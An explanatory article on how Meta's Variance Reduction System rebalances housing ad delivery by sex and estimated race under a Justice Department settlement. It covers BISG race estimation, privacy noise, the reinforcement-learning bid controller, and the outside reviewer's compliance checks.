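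Chance makes some shortfall unavoidable. Suppose an eligible audience is half women and Meta ignores sex. An ad with 300 impressions would still have a variance above 5% about 8% of the time. With four racial groups, more shares can deviate by chance. Using the eligible shares from the earlier example, luck alone would give a 300-impression ad an average variance by race of 3.4%.

But chance produces less skew in ads with more impressions. At 1,000 impressions, chance alone would produce an average skew of 1.9%, while the final targets still let 39% of larger ads exceed 5%. Repeated showings to the same people would add to the chance variation, as would the random noise Meta adds for privacy. Even so, the targets seem to leave room for considerable real skew.

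During their monthly meetings the parties also discussed "confidence-based" measures. Such a measure might count a gap only if it was too large to be due to chance. That would be fairer to Meta, but ads shown to few people would nearly always pass, because chance can explain almost any gap in a small audience. Fixed thresholds are cruder but easier to check.

The targets show that the parties expected skew by race to be harder to correct than skew by sex. The letter does not include coverage figures from before the new system, so readers cannot tell from the targets alone how much improvement Meta was promising.

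### Estimating race from a surname and a ZIP code

According to Meta, privacy and civil rights experts had advised against collecting users' race directly or inferring it for identifiable people. *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race* (Alao, Bogen and colleagues, 2021) described methods the company was then piloting to compare racial groups while protecting users' privacy. The settlement adopted one such method, a privacy-enhanced version of Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), but let Meta switch to another method that worked reasonably well.

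BISG, which the research organisation RAND developed, estimates a person's race from their surname and ZIP code. It starts with US census data on the racial make-up of people with each common surname. It then adjusts the estimate using census data on the racial make-up of the person's ZIP code.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black. A man with that name lives in a ZIP code that is home to 1 in every 10,000 white Americans and 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans. Multiply each surname figure by the matching location figure:

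- White: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
- Black: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

The total is 1.8, so the probability that he is Black is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 67%, and the probability that he is white is 33%. If the same fraction of each population lived in his area, his location would not affect the estimate, and he would be 60% likely to be white. The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated.

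If one group's probability is above 50%, Meta then counts the person entirely as a member of that group, so this man counts as Black. If no group's probability is above 50%, Meta counts the person as "unknown" and excludes them from the race figures. It also excludes people whose ZIP code is missing or has too few residents, and impressions from any day when fewer than ten people were in the ad's eligible or actual audience.

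Timmaraju and colleagues describe how Meta measures the racial makeup of an ad's audience without keeping a list of users' races. As people see an ad, the system collects their surnames and ZIP codes in a batch. When the batch is large enough, a separate tool estimates the race of the people in it and returns only a count for each group. The system adds these counts to the ad's running totals and clears the batch.

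### Errors in the labels

The 50% cut-off discards information. Of 300 people with the same surname and ZIP code as the man above, about 200 should be Black and 100 white, but all 300 count as Black. In the other ZIP code, about 120 of the 300 should be Black, but all 300 count as white. Because white people are the majority in most of the country, the method is likely to count Black people as white more often than the reverse.

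*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) measured this problem in racial labels for North Carolina voters, whose self-reported race is public. Giving each voter the most likely label substantially undercounted voters of colour. The paper attributed 16.3 percentage points of the undercount to errors in the probabilities and 11.9 to turning them into labels. The labels came from a commercial vendor's model, so Meta's error could be larger or smaller. Adding up probabilities, so that the man counts as 0.67 of a Black user and 0.33 of a white one, would avoid the error from labelling but would not correct the probabilities.

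Heidemann, Imana and Korolova tested BISG on 100,000 North Carolina voters, using the same 50% cut-off as Meta. Of the people it labelled Black, about half were Black and 47% were white. Of those it labelled white, 14% were Black. Raising the cut-off to 70% reduced the share of white people among those labelled Black to 38%, but left more people without a label. Guidehouse considered 50% reasonable and cited literature that describes 50% to 60% as a good compromise, though it later found that Meta's figures were sensitive to the choice of cut-off.

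These error rates are for one state, where Black and white residents share many surnames. They should not be applied to Hispanic or Asian users, whose surnames are often more distinctive.

### How wrong labels hide skew

Heidemann and his colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, mislabelling always makes the skew look smaller in an audit comparing two ads. They had expected it to make an ad look more skewed about as often as less skewed.

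The same thing can happen to variance. Suppose BISG labels 1,000 people Black and 1,000 white, and all of them are equally active on Facebook. If we round the North Carolina error rates and ignore other races, 500 of the first group and 140 of the second are actually Black. The eligible audience is 32% Black, but the labels make it look 50% Black.

Now suppose the system shows an ad once to 10% of the white people and only 5% of the Black people:

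| | True race | Labelled race |
|---|---|---|
| Black impressions | 32 | 75 |
| White impressions | 136 | 93 |
| Black share of impressions | 19% | 45% |
| Black share of eligible audience | 32% | 50% |
| Variance | 13% | 5% |

The measured variance is well below the 10% threshold even though the true variance is well above it. Half the people labelled Black are white and see the ad at the full rate, which hides most of the shortfall among those who are Black.

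The example, like the proof, assumes that delivery depends on a person's true race, not the label. Heidemann and his colleagues think this is roughly right for Meta, since its system uses detailed records of behaviour that probably track race better than a surname and ZIP code do. But if delivery depended mainly on where people live, the labels could exaggerate the racial skew, because they also depend on location. The paper cites a study of Uber users that found errors in both directions, though the estimates could still help show which group was worse off.

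According to the paper, its proof does not directly apply to Meta's system, which does not compare pairs of ads. The proof is still a good reason to treat a low variance by race more cautiously than a low variance by sex.

### Adding noise to the counts

Meta also adds a random number to each count, a technique called differential privacy, to avoid revealing how it labelled any one person. Without this noise, if an ad's report showed 14 Black viewers, then 15 after one more person saw the ad, anyone who knew who that person was would learn that Meta had labelled them Black. The noise must be large enough that the reported count would be almost as likely with or without any one record.

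A parameter called epsilon (ε) defines "almost". In the strict version of differential privacy, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.65 when ε is 0.5. A smaller ε gives more privacy and needs more noise. The version that Timmaraju and colleagues describe also has a second parameter, delta (δ), which allows a tiny departure from that limit. When one record changes a count by at most one, the typical size of the noise is:

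**standard deviation = √(2 × ln(1.25 ÷ δ)) ÷ ε**

With illustrative settings of ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, this comes to about 10. Imana and colleagues report that Meta's documentation does not disclose its ε.

Meta needs to correct an ad while it is running, so it adds fresh noise to each batch of impressions and sums the noisy counts. In a batch of 100 impressions, noise of 10 could easily make a true count of 14 appear as 4 or 24. Over 100 such batches, much of the noise cancels out, and the typical error grows only to about 100, or 1% of the 10,000 impressions. Adding noise once at the end would give an error of about 0.1%.

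The noise therefore affects both the measurements that guide the system while an ad runs and the final ones that Meta reports. It usually makes a well-balanced ad look worse, because the ad's variance is already close to zero and noise can raise it but cannot push it below zero. The outside reviewer later tested how large this effect was.

Meta also uses four racial groups instead of BISG's six because of noise. It found that the smallest groups were too small to measure in short batches with the privacy protection it wanted, so it combined Asian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and multiracial users into one group. If an ad reached too few Asian users and too many Native American users, the two errors could cancel out and the combined group would show no variance.

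Imana and colleagues question whether the protection is worth its drawbacks. BISG is public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can already make the same racial estimate, and Meta shares the figures with the reviewer, not with advertisers. Their objection is strong for the racial estimate but weaker for the fact that a particular person saw a particular ad, which nobody can work out from the census.

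### Is the eligible audience the right standard?

All of these measurements compare the audience that saw an ad with the audience eligible to see it. If women account for 60% of the eligible impressions, the goal is for them to receive 60% of the ad's impressions, not 50%. Meta and the government agreed on this baseline.

Splitting an ad's impressions equally between racial groups would be impractical. In an area where 5% of eligible users are Black and the rest are white, it would mean showing the ad to each Black user 19 times as often as to each white user. A national standard would be no better, since a landlord in Maine gains little from an audience that matches the country's demographics.

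The baseline also fits the government's accusation that Meta's system skewed the audience after the advertiser had chosen it. Comparing the audience before and after the system acts isolates that change. The 2019 limits on targeting had already made advertisers' choices less likely to be discriminatory.

Timmaraju and colleagues relate the baseline to two standard definitions of fairness. "Equal opportunity" requires that qualified people have the same chance of a good outcome whatever their group, while "demographic parity" requires the same chance for each group regardless of who is qualified. The baseline resembles equal opportunity if fitting the advertiser's targeting makes someone qualified to see the ad, and demographic parity if targeting is only a rough guess at who might want a home. Both comparisons are loose, because the baseline concerns groups' shares of impressions and does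 not guarantee any individual an equal chance.

Meta objected that the baseline does not account for users' interest in an ad. By contrast, comparisons of hiring rates account for qualifications, and comparisons of lending account for borrowers' finances. If one group really is less interested in an ad, showing it to them anyway may displace one they would have found more useful. The objection is fair for jewellery or golf ads but less persuasive for housing ads, where an apparent lack of interest can reflect past exclusion.

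Other critics could object that the baseline is too lenient on Meta because it doesn't account for unequal use of the platform. If Black residents of a city use Facebook less than white residents, an ad can match its eligible audience and still under-represent them compared with the city's population. Imana and colleagues saw a similar effect when they uploaded lists with equal numbers of Black and white voters. Meta matched more of the white voters to accounts, so the usable audience was about 57% white. With the correction turned on, an average of 58% of their ads' impressions went to white users, which was close to the baseline but well above the lists' 50%.

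The baseline also depends on the location the advertiser chooses. The 15-mile minimum radius helps where a white suburb borders a Black one, because the circle includes both. It helps much less where segregation extends over a wider area, and a landlord can still centre the circle on the whiter side of a city. If white users account for 90% of the eligible impressions in that circle, an ad that delivers 90% of its impressions to them has a variance of zero.

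## January 2023: how the Variance Reduction System changes bids

Meta switched on the VRS for housing ads in the United States on 9 January 2023. The VRS changes a housing ad's bid just before each auction, which makes the ad more likely to win for some users and, in one version, less likely for others. It does not replace the models that predict who will click.

### From one measurement to the next

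When a leasing agent's apartment ad starts to run, the system goes through a loop that Meta set out at the launch:

1. The ad competes without any correction until it has collected a fixed number of impressions, called k.
2. Meta counts these impressions by sex and estimated race, and adds random noise to the counts.
3. It compares each group's share with the eligible ratio to see which groups have received too few impressions and which too many.
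4. Whenever the ad enters another auction, a program called the controller takes this result and a summary of the user who might see the ad, and chooses how to adjust the bid.
5. The auction runs as usual. After another k impressions Meta updates the counts, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until the ad ends.

Meta calls each stretch of k impressions an episode. It has not published the value of k, but used 15 as an illustration. At that value, an ad with 15,000 impressions would have 1,000 episodes and one with 150 would have ten, so the system has fewer chances to correct small ads.

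A smaller k would allow more corrections but would add noise more often. If the noise is about 10 per count, as in the illustration of differential privacy, and k is 15, an ad with 1,000 impressions goes through about 67 batches, and the noise in each group's total grows to about 82, or 8% of the impressions. If k is 100, the noise for the same ad is only about 3%, but an ad with 300 impressions is a third of the way through its run before any correction begins.

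The measurements also arrive late because several pieces of software have to process them, and the delay matters more when impressions suddenly surge. Imana and colleagues saw the system take effect a few hours into their test ads. While an ad is running, Meta has to estimate the eligible ratio from recent activity because it cannot know who will log in later. If a big sports event then brings in an unusual mix of users, the system may have been adjusting bids toward the wrong ratio.

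### Two ways to balance an auction

The controller works through a multiplier on the bid. Meta already used such multipliers for pacing, which means spreading an advertiser's budget over the ad's run. Timmaraju and colleagues give the new auction score as:

**total value = value of the impression to the advertiser × VRS multiplier + ad quality**

The value of an impression is the bid times the estimated action rate. In the earlier example, an ad was worth 12 cents for group A and 10 cents for group B, and the best competing ad was worth 11 cents half the time and 9 cents the other half.

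Suppose each group has 1,000 auctions, and leave aside the advertiser's budget and the price of each impression. There are two ways to reach parity:

| | Value for A | Value for B | Impressions in A | Impressions in B | Variance | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12 cents | 10 cents | 1,000 | 500 | 17% | 17 |
| Raise the value for B (multiplier 1.15) | 12 cents | 11.5 cents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% | 22 |
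| Cut the value for A (multiplier 0.9) | 10.8 cents | 10 cents | 500 | 500 | 0% | 11 |

Raising the value for B lets the ad win the auctions it was losing to the 11-cent rival. Cutting the value for A makes the ad lose 500 auctions it used to win, and people in group B see it no more often. This levelling down gets the same perfect score under the settlement as raising the value for B.

In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) objects that nothing requires Meta to keep total impressions from falling. Other systems carry a similar risk, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* identifies cases in which constraints meant to make a system fairer left some subgroups significantly worse off.

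Lowering bids for group A can still help group B when the budget is limited. If the agent's money would otherwise have run out on Tuesday, she can use what she does not spend on group A to reach group B on Wednesday. Whether this happens depends on prices and budgets, so the later tests on live ads matter.

### How hard the system pushes

The example uses the exact multipliers needed for parity, but Meta's engineers chose one fixed multiplier for all upward adjustments. For each of many past auctions, they calculated the multiplier that would have raised a housing ad's score to match the highest one. If ad quality is ignored, an ad worth 10 cents would have needed a multiplier of 1.1 to match a rival worth 11 cents. They then chose a multiplier large enough to bring the ad to the top about 40% of the time.

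Timmaraju and colleagues tested two versions of the system. In the first, the controller either raises the ad's bid or leaves it alone. In the second, it lowers the bid whenever the first version would have left it alone. They chose a downward multiplier low enough to send the ad to the bottom of the auction about 85% of the time.

Pushing an ad down is therefore much more reliable than pushing it up. An ad that moves up may still lose, while an ad that drops to the bottom has almost no chance of winning, and it would usually have lost from the middle anyway. In the second version, once the first episode is over, the controller pushes the ad either up or down in every auction it enters.

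### Learning whom to boost

Meta trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. The designers have to specify what the program can observe (the state), what it can do (the actions) and what counts as success (the reward).

The state consists of a user embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises what a person has done on Meta's platforms, and the direction of the ad's current skew. For skew, the controller for sex receives only whether women have had too many or too few impressions, and a separate controller for race receives the same information for each of the four racial groups.

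The actions are to push the ad up or to make no adjustment. The reward comes at the end of each episode:

**reward = new impressions for underserved groups − new impressions for overserved groups**

If women are underserved and an episode of 15 impressions goes to nine women and six men, the reward is 9 − 6 = 3. If it goes to six women and nine men, the reward is −3. (The actual counts include noise.)

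This formula doesn't account for the size of a gap. In the earlier example of variance by race, an impression for a Black or Hispanic user would lower the reward by one, although Black users' share was ten percentage points too high and Hispanic users' share was only two points too high. The controller works like a heater that is either on or off. This is simple but can overshoot, especially when noise makes a small gap appear to have the opposite sign.

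The reward also leaves out clicks, costs and the number of people who see the ad. It therefore does not favor the first route to parity over the second, although the engineers could still use the multipliers to influence which one the controller takes.

Meta counts people only in batches, so the controller gets one total for k impressions and has to infer which users contributed to it. This is like working out the price of each item from receipts that show only totals. A neural network assigns a value to each user in the episode, and training adjusts the network until the values add up to roughly the reward.

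Suppose women are underserved, and the embedding records only whether a user follows a gardening page. Episodes with ten followers and five non-followers have an average reward of 4, and episodes with five followers and ten non-followers have an average reward of −1. The only values that fit both averages are +0.6 per follower and −0.4 per non-follower, since 10 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.4 = 4 and 5 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.4 = −1. The controller will then raise the ad's bid for followers.

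The engineers did not use reinforcement learning's standard planning algorithms, because boosting an ad for one user does not change who opens the app next. The controller only has to pick the better action for the current user. Most other reinforcement learning systems have to plan ahead because earlier actions affect later ones, as moves do in chess.

### Training in a simulator

The controllers learned from simulated auctions before being used in real ones. The simulator reran auctions from logs of real ad requests, which included the competing ads, the user's embedding and the number of spots available, and applied random boosts to housing ads.

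Timmaraju and colleagues kept only the episodes in which every impression followed a boost. They also made a mirrored copy of each one, so if women were underserved in the original, they were overserved in the copy, and the reward changed sign. The controllers therefore trained equally on correcting skew in each direction.

In the engineers' account, the controller's learned rule stays fixed while the system runs, and only the measurements fed into it change. Meta planned to retrain the system periodically using the results of finished ads. Meta's launch paper, however, describes the controller as experimenting with different strategies during an ad's run, which could suggest that it learns afresh from each ad.

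### Correcting for sex and race without being told either

Meta does not give the controller anyone's sex, age or estimated race. To make the embeddings, Meta trains a model to predict clicks on ads. One half of the model processes information about the user, and the other half processes information about the ad. The output of the user half is the embedding, which Meta recalculates every day. The engineers exclude inputs that contain protected characteristics or are derived from them.

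The embedding can still carry information about users' sex. In the gardening example, the controller receives +1 for each woman and −1 for each man, so an average value of 0.6 per follower means that 80% of followers are women. The controller has learned to guess users' sex without being given the sex of any individual user.

Research on other recommender systems supports this. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) explains that user summaries built only from what people consume can implicitly encode sensitive attributes, and tests ways to remove gender and age. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites earlier work that inferred users' gender from their ratings, starting with the known gender of only a small number of users. Neither paper examined Meta's embeddings, but Meta has far more data on its users than ratings alone.

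Meta concedes that its user summaries probably have "some correlation" with the characteristics it wants to balance, but notes that behaviour also depends on many other things, such as the time of day, the news and whether someone is scrolling through Facebook or Instagram. This gives limited reassurance, because the training rewards the controller for finding whichever part of the summary does track sex or race.

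The VRS can reduce skew only because user embeddings still contain some information about sex. Without it, the controller's choice of whose bids to raise would be no better than random. The same kind of leftover information kept Special Ad Audiences biased.

The controller's guesses about users' groups need not be very accurate. If it correctly identifies the group of 80% of users in the auction example, it raises the ad's value for 800 of the 1,000 people in group B. The ad wins all 800 of those auctions and half of the other 200, for a total of 900. It still wins all 1,000 auctions for group A, including those where the controller boosted it by mistake. The variance falls from 17% to under 3%.

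Two other safeguards do little to change this. Noise in the totals makes it harder for the controller to learn precise facts about individuals, but it averages out over many episodes. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) also mentions the idea of rotating the embeddings with a secret matrix, which could stop an outsider from reconstructing how Meta made them. But rotation doesn't change the distances between users, so a controller trained on the rotated embeddings could still separate the groups.

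Even if the system ends up acting on a guess at users' races, keeping no list of them reduces the harm that a leak or misuse of the data could cause. Meta also notes that some researchers favour using demographic data directly to correct unequal outcomes, but that the law may not allow it. Without the labels, the correction is less accurate and harder for outsiders to inspect.

Meta also said it was removing three kinds of inputs from the ordinary models that deliver housing, employment and credit ads in the United States and Canada: protected characteristics that users had reported, inputs whose names suggested such characteristics, and the interest categories banned from targeting in 2019. Its list of characteristics was much longer than the Fair Housing Act's and included income, smoking and credit history. But searching by name misses related inputs whose names don't suggest a protected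 characteristic, a weakness it shares with the 2019 rule on targeting categories.

### When sex and race point in different directions

Each auction has only one bid to adjust, so the system must combine the outputs of two controllers. Timmaraju and colleagues gave each controller one vote, with a tie meaning no adjustment. They also tried giving more weight to the characteristic with the larger variance, but report that equal votes worked best.

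Suppose an ad has reached too few women and too few white users, and too many men and Black users. For a white woman, both controllers signal a higher bid. For a Black man, neither does. For a Black woman or a white man, only one does, so the bid does not change.

The second version of the system lowers the bid where the first made no adjustment. If that applies to ties too, as the engineers' description implies, the system would raise the bid for white women and lower it for everyone else. A Black woman would become less likely to see the ad even though women have had too few impressions. This pattern would last only until the measurements change direction, but until then the rule would tend to make the ad lose impressions rather than win them.

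### What Meta's tests found

Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions in the simulator and then in a two-week experiment on live ads, with a control group of ads that ran without the system. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, they measured the share whose variance was above 10%. The table shows the percentage by which the system reduced that share compared with the control group.

| Version | Simulation, sex | Simulation, race | Live ads, sex | Live ads, race |
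|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up only | 84% | 51% | 54% | 30% |
| Up and down | 92% | 68% | 76% | 54% |

The system worked by this measure, and it worked better for sex than for race in every test. Race has more groups to balance, and its labels come from surnames and ZIP codes. The live results were worse than the simulated ones. The engineers attribute this to the demands of running the software for real users and to differences between the simulator and real auctions. The benefit rose sharply in the first few days and usually took two weeks to level off.

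The 54% figure is the relative reduction in the share of ads with a variance by race above 10%. It is not the share of ads that became balanced or the drop in average variance. If 40% of ads had a variance above 10% without the system, about 18% would still be above it with the system. If 20% had started there, about 9% would remain. The engineers do not give the control group's share, so readers cannot tell which example is closer to the truth.

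The settlement required that, by the end of 2023, at most 19.9% of ads with 300 or more impressions have a variance by race above 10%. A system as effective as the better live version would meet that target if no more than about 43% of ads exceeded 10% without it. The equivalent limit for sex is about 41%.

Adding the downward push raised the live improvement for race from 30% to 54%. That gave Meta a strong reason to use it, since the settlement measured only variance. But the downward push also makes it possible to level down, and Timmaraju and colleagues do not report how it affected total impressions or the number of people reached.

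They also give no figures for clicks, advertisers' costs or Meta's revenue. Meta had said only that changing a pacing multiplier does "not necessarily" change what advertisers pay, because the price also depends on the competing ads. That leaves open whether costs rose, although Meta had the data to answer this because it ran the experiment and billed the advertisers.

### What remains undisclosed

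The engineers published the system's formulas and training method, which is unusual detail for a commercial ad platform. But they left out the numbers needed to predict its effect on an ad, including k, the strength of the noise, the values of the two multipliers, and how accurately the controllers estimate a user's group. They also do not say which of the two versions Meta put into use, though Imana and colleagues describe the live system as pushing bids both up and down.

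Advertisers learn even less. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta does not tell them whether the VRS raised or lowered their bids, or how this affected their costs. If an ad reaches fewer people in March than in February, the advertiser cannot tell whether the VRS, a new competitor or the ad's photograph caused the drop.

### Jobs, credit and Canada

Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, as Austin reported in October 2023. This carried some commercial risk, since Meta itself warned that advertisers might move to platforms without such limits.

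The system launched without the age correction that Austin had promised. Meta planned to sort users into two age groups, divided at 40. In Canada, where Meta also planned to use the system, the correction may be even narrower, because Meta said in January 2023 that it could estimate race only in the United States.

Job ads raise a problem that housing ads mostly do not, because the VRS aims for the mix of people who fit the advertiser's targeting, whether or not they can do the job. If most of the trained nurses in a hospital's eligible audience are women, balancing the ad by sex will show it to more men who cannot apply. To account for qualifications, Meta would have to know them, and it could then use them to justify a skew that had nothing to do with training.

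In January 2025 Meta replaced the credit category in the United States with a broader one for financial products and services. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for developers updated in May 2026, applies the targeting limits to this whole category but does not mention the VRS. Meta has published no variance targets for job or financial ads, so it can say it uses the VRS for them without committing to any particular result. Imana and colleagues later tested whether job and credit ads got the same correction as housing ads.

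## 2023 to 2026: what the outside reviewer checked and could not see

Guidehouse verified the coverage figures that the settlement required Meta to report every four months. Meta had proposed the firm, and the Justice Department had consented.

Companies usually choose their own financial auditors too, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason not to upset it. The government's power to refuse a candidate for reviewer gave some protection against this. When the department announced the settlement in 2022, it said that Meta would have to give the reviewer any information needed to verify compliance, and that the court would resolve disputes over what Meta had to disclose.

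Guidehouse only had to verify whether Meta had met the agreed numbers. It did not have to judge whether those numbers were strict enough, whether the VRS was well designed, or whether Meta's housing ads now complied with the Fair Housing Act.

### The coverage figures

The first five reports cover January 2023 to August 2024, just under half the time the targets were in force. The table gives the coverage Meta reported in each period, with the target in brackets.

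| Measure | Jan–Apr 2023 | May–Aug 2023 | Sep–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ads with at least 300 impressions** | | | | | |
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 87.6% (80.6%) | 93.5% (84.8%) | 93.8% (90.2%) | 94.2% (90.2%) | 93.7% (90.2%) |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.1% (68.5%) | 86.7% (73.4%) | 83.8% (78.3%) | 84.2% (78.3%) | 86.3% (78.3%) |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 75.6% (69.7%) | 80.1% (74.0%) | 81.3% (80.1%) | 81.4% (80.1%) | 83.8% (80.1%) |
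| Race, variance up to 5% | 52.1% (48.5%) | 57.6% (52.6%) | 58.8% (56.8%) | 59.5% (56.8%) | 64.0% (56.8%) |
| **Ads with over 1,000 impressions** | | | | | |
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 89.7% (82.6%) | 94.5% (87.2%) | 94.8% (91.7%) | 95.5% (91.7%) | 95.1% (91.7%) |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 81.6% (73.2%) | 89.1% (79.1%) | 86.9% (84.5%) | 87.5% (84.5%) | 89.0% (84.5%) |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 77.2% (72.2%) | 81.0% (76.1%) | 82.3% (81.0%) | 82.9% (81.0%) | 85.5% (81.0%) |
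| Race, variance up to 5% | 56.7% (54.3%) | 61.6% (57.5%) | 63.4% (61.0%) | 64.3% (61.0%) | 68.8% (61.0%) |

Meta met all 40 targets. It came closest to missing one in late 2023, when race coverage at the 10% threshold for ads with at least 300 impressions was 1.2 percentage points above the target.

By August 2023, Meta had met the final targets, due that December, on all eight measures. From then on, it only had to not fall below them. Coverage by sex at the 5% threshold fell from 86.7% to 83.8% in the next period, but Meta still passed comfortably.

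The results for race kept improving after the targets stopped rising. But in the summer of 2024, about 16% of ads with at least 300 impressions had a variance by race above 10%, and 36% had a variance above 5%.

### How much did the VRS improve delivery?

These figures cannot show how much the VRS changed ad delivery, because they include no coverage from before it. The 75.6% of ads within the 10% threshold for race in early 2023 would be a small gain if the share in 2022 had been 70%, but a large one if it had been only 45%.

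The two-week experiment that Meta's engineers ran allows a rough guess at what share of ads would have had a variance by race above 10% without the system. In the experiment, the better version of the system cut that share by 54%, and the weaker version cut it by 30%. In early 2023, with the system running, the share was 24.4%. Without it, the share would have been about 53% (24.4 ÷ 0.46) if the live system was as effective as the better version, or about 35% (24.4 ÷ 0.70) if it was as effective as the weaker one.

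If this guess is right, coverage without the VRS would have been between 47% and 65%, so the improvement was fairly large. But the range is wide, and the experiment used different ads at a different time. Meta could have settled the question by publishing its coverage figure from 2022.

The later rise, from 75.6% to 83.8%, is also hard to interpret. Meta may have improved the VRS, advertisers may have changed their ads, or Meta may have changed the models that predict who will click.

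In 2024, Meta also began to count ads that had started in an earlier period. The change seems to have had little effect on coverage, although it could have raised it, since a longer run gives the VRS more chances to correct an ad. Race coverage at the 10% threshold rose by only 0.1 points when the change took effect.

### What a perfect match proves

To check the coverage figures, Guidehouse used a table from Meta in which each row listed one ad's scrambled ID number, its start and end dates, and counts by sex and estimated race for both the eligible audience and the ad's impressions. The firm converted the counts to percentages, calculated each ad's variance, and counted how many ads fell within each threshold.

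The reviewer's results matched Meta's for all 40 figures, to a tenth of a percentage point. This shows that Meta correctly calculated its published percentages from its table. It is weak evidence that the table is right, because repeating the calculations could miss errors or omissions in the underlying data.

The fourth report described a fault in Meta's calculation that left out 30,063 ads between January and April 2024, although the VRS had processed them. Advertisers had placed these ads in more than one of Meta's special categories, such as housing and credit. Meta's figures still matched the outside reviewer's exactly because both firms had left out the same ads.

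Guidehouse learned of the problem from Meta on 8 May 2024. Meta's compliance report, dated 30 May, still excluded the ads. Adding them lowered coverage on all eight measures, which means the omitted ads exceeded the thresholds more often than the ads Meta had counted. Race coverage at the 10% threshold, for ads with at least 300 impressions, fell from 81.4% to 80.5%, still above the 80.1% target.

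The table also had no column for reach and no comparison group of ads without the correction. The firm therefore could not tell whether an ad had become balanced through repeated showings to the same people or through levelling down.

### A million invented users

To fill in the table, Meta has to draw a sample of the eligible audience, estimate people's race and add up their impressions. Guidehouse could not repeat these steps for real users because the data on individuals was not available. Meta's software holds the full eligible audience for an ad only briefly, while it draws the sample.

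For its second report, the firm therefore invented a million users, each with a surname from census lists, a ZIP code, a sex and a level of activity on Meta's platforms. It also invented 1,000 housing ads and the number of times each user had seen each one. The firm and Meta then each ran this data through their own version of the calculation.

The test could detect differences between the two firms' counts. In the second report, Meta's software put about 150,000 people in the "other" racial group, while Guidehouse put about 158,000. Meta provided analyses showing that the firms had prepared the census data differently and that the privacy noise explained the rest of the gap. By the fourth report, which used ten million invented users, the firms' counts for each group differed by at most 0.02%.

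This is good evidence that Meta's software carries out the agreed method. It doesn't show whether the method labels real people correctly, because the firms compared their estimates with each other, not with anyone's actual race. According to Guidehouse's description, the second dataset also assigned ZIP codes in proportion to population, without regard to race. The invented population therefore had no residential segregation, which is what makes ZIP codes useful for estimating race.

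### The samples that came back short

The invented users did help uncover one fault. Meta measures an ad's eligible audience from a daily sample. In October 2023 Guidehouse wrote that the largest sample was 5,000 users, and that a safeguard kept the software from returning fewer than 3,750 when it requested 5,000.

By the next report, neither statement was true of the live system. While looking into the results of the invented-data test, Meta found that the live system requested 6,000 users, not 5,000, and that the software sometimes returned far smaller samples without raising an alert. Between 24 November and 31 December 2023, about one sample in ten contained fewer than 75% of the users requested.

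The reviewer could not have found this by recalculating coverage, so it is the best argument for having tested the earlier steps. It also shows how heavily the reviewer relied on Meta's description of its own software, which was wrong in this case.

Guidehouse then estimated the largest effect the fault could have had by counting every ad with a sample of fewer than 385 users as a failure. This lowered coverage by at most 0.04 points. Meta had data for only 38 of the period's 122 days, so Guidehouse multiplied the effect by 122 ÷ 38, which gave at most 0.13 points. Meta's narrowest margin was 1.2 points, so it still passed. Meta replaced the faulty component on 16 January 2024.

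The choice of 385 is odd. It comes from a standard formula for the number of people needed to estimate a percentage to within 5 points, with 95% confidence:

**sample size = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 385**

A sample of 385 has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is as large as the stricter of the two variance thresholds. If an audience is half women, a sample that size could easily put the figure at 46%, and an ad delivered perfectly evenly would appear to have a variance of 4%. That margin is acceptable for opinion polls but too loose here. It probably did little harm, because most samples contained thousands of people. With 4,500, the margin of error is about 1.5 points.

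Sampling can also shift coverage when there is no malfunction. In the second report's invented data, race coverage at the 5% threshold was 39.2% for the full audience but averaged 43.6% in Meta's samples. That 4.4-point difference is slightly larger than the 4.1-point margin by which Meta beat one of its real targets in the same period.

Subtracting one from the other would be wrong because the invented ads were not distributed like real ones, and in the next three reports Meta's samples gave slightly lower race coverage at that threshold than the full audience did. Guidehouse accepted the effect of sampling because the agreement on the targets provided for it and the samples were reasonably large.

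### Noise and the 50% cut-off

Guidehouse also used its invented data to test how the privacy noise and the 50% cut-off for BISG labels affect the race figures. The table shows race coverage at the 10% threshold in each test. The third and fourth rows include only ads with at least 300 impressions.

| Report | Invented users | 50% cut-off, no noise | 50% cut-off, noise | 60% cut-off, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
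| First | About 10,000 | 96.0% | 85.3% | 59.5% |
| Second | 1 million | 74.5% | 73.7% | 81.4% |
| Third | 1 million | 84.2% | 83.3% | 84.6% |
| Fourth | 10 million | 89.1% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

In the first test, noise lowered coverage by more than ten points. The drop was larger at the 5% threshold, from 54.2% to 32.9%. Nearly a third of the invented ads had a variance within one point of 5%, so a small change was enough to push many of them over the threshold.

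Noise had much less effect in the larger datasets, as expected, because noise of a given size matters less when the counts are bigger. The first result is therefore a poor guide to Meta's real coverage, but the variance figure for a single ad can still be unreliable. When Meta ran the first dataset through its software 30 times, changing only the noise, one ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. Even with ten million users, one ad's variance ranged from 1.7% to 12.5%.

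Coverage is steadier because it counts thousands of ads, and the ads that noise moves across the threshold in one direction partly offset those it moves in the other. With ten million users, coverage at the 5% threshold stayed between 54.2% and 55.0% in all 30 runs. Results are much less reliable for judging whether a particular ad reached a fair audience.

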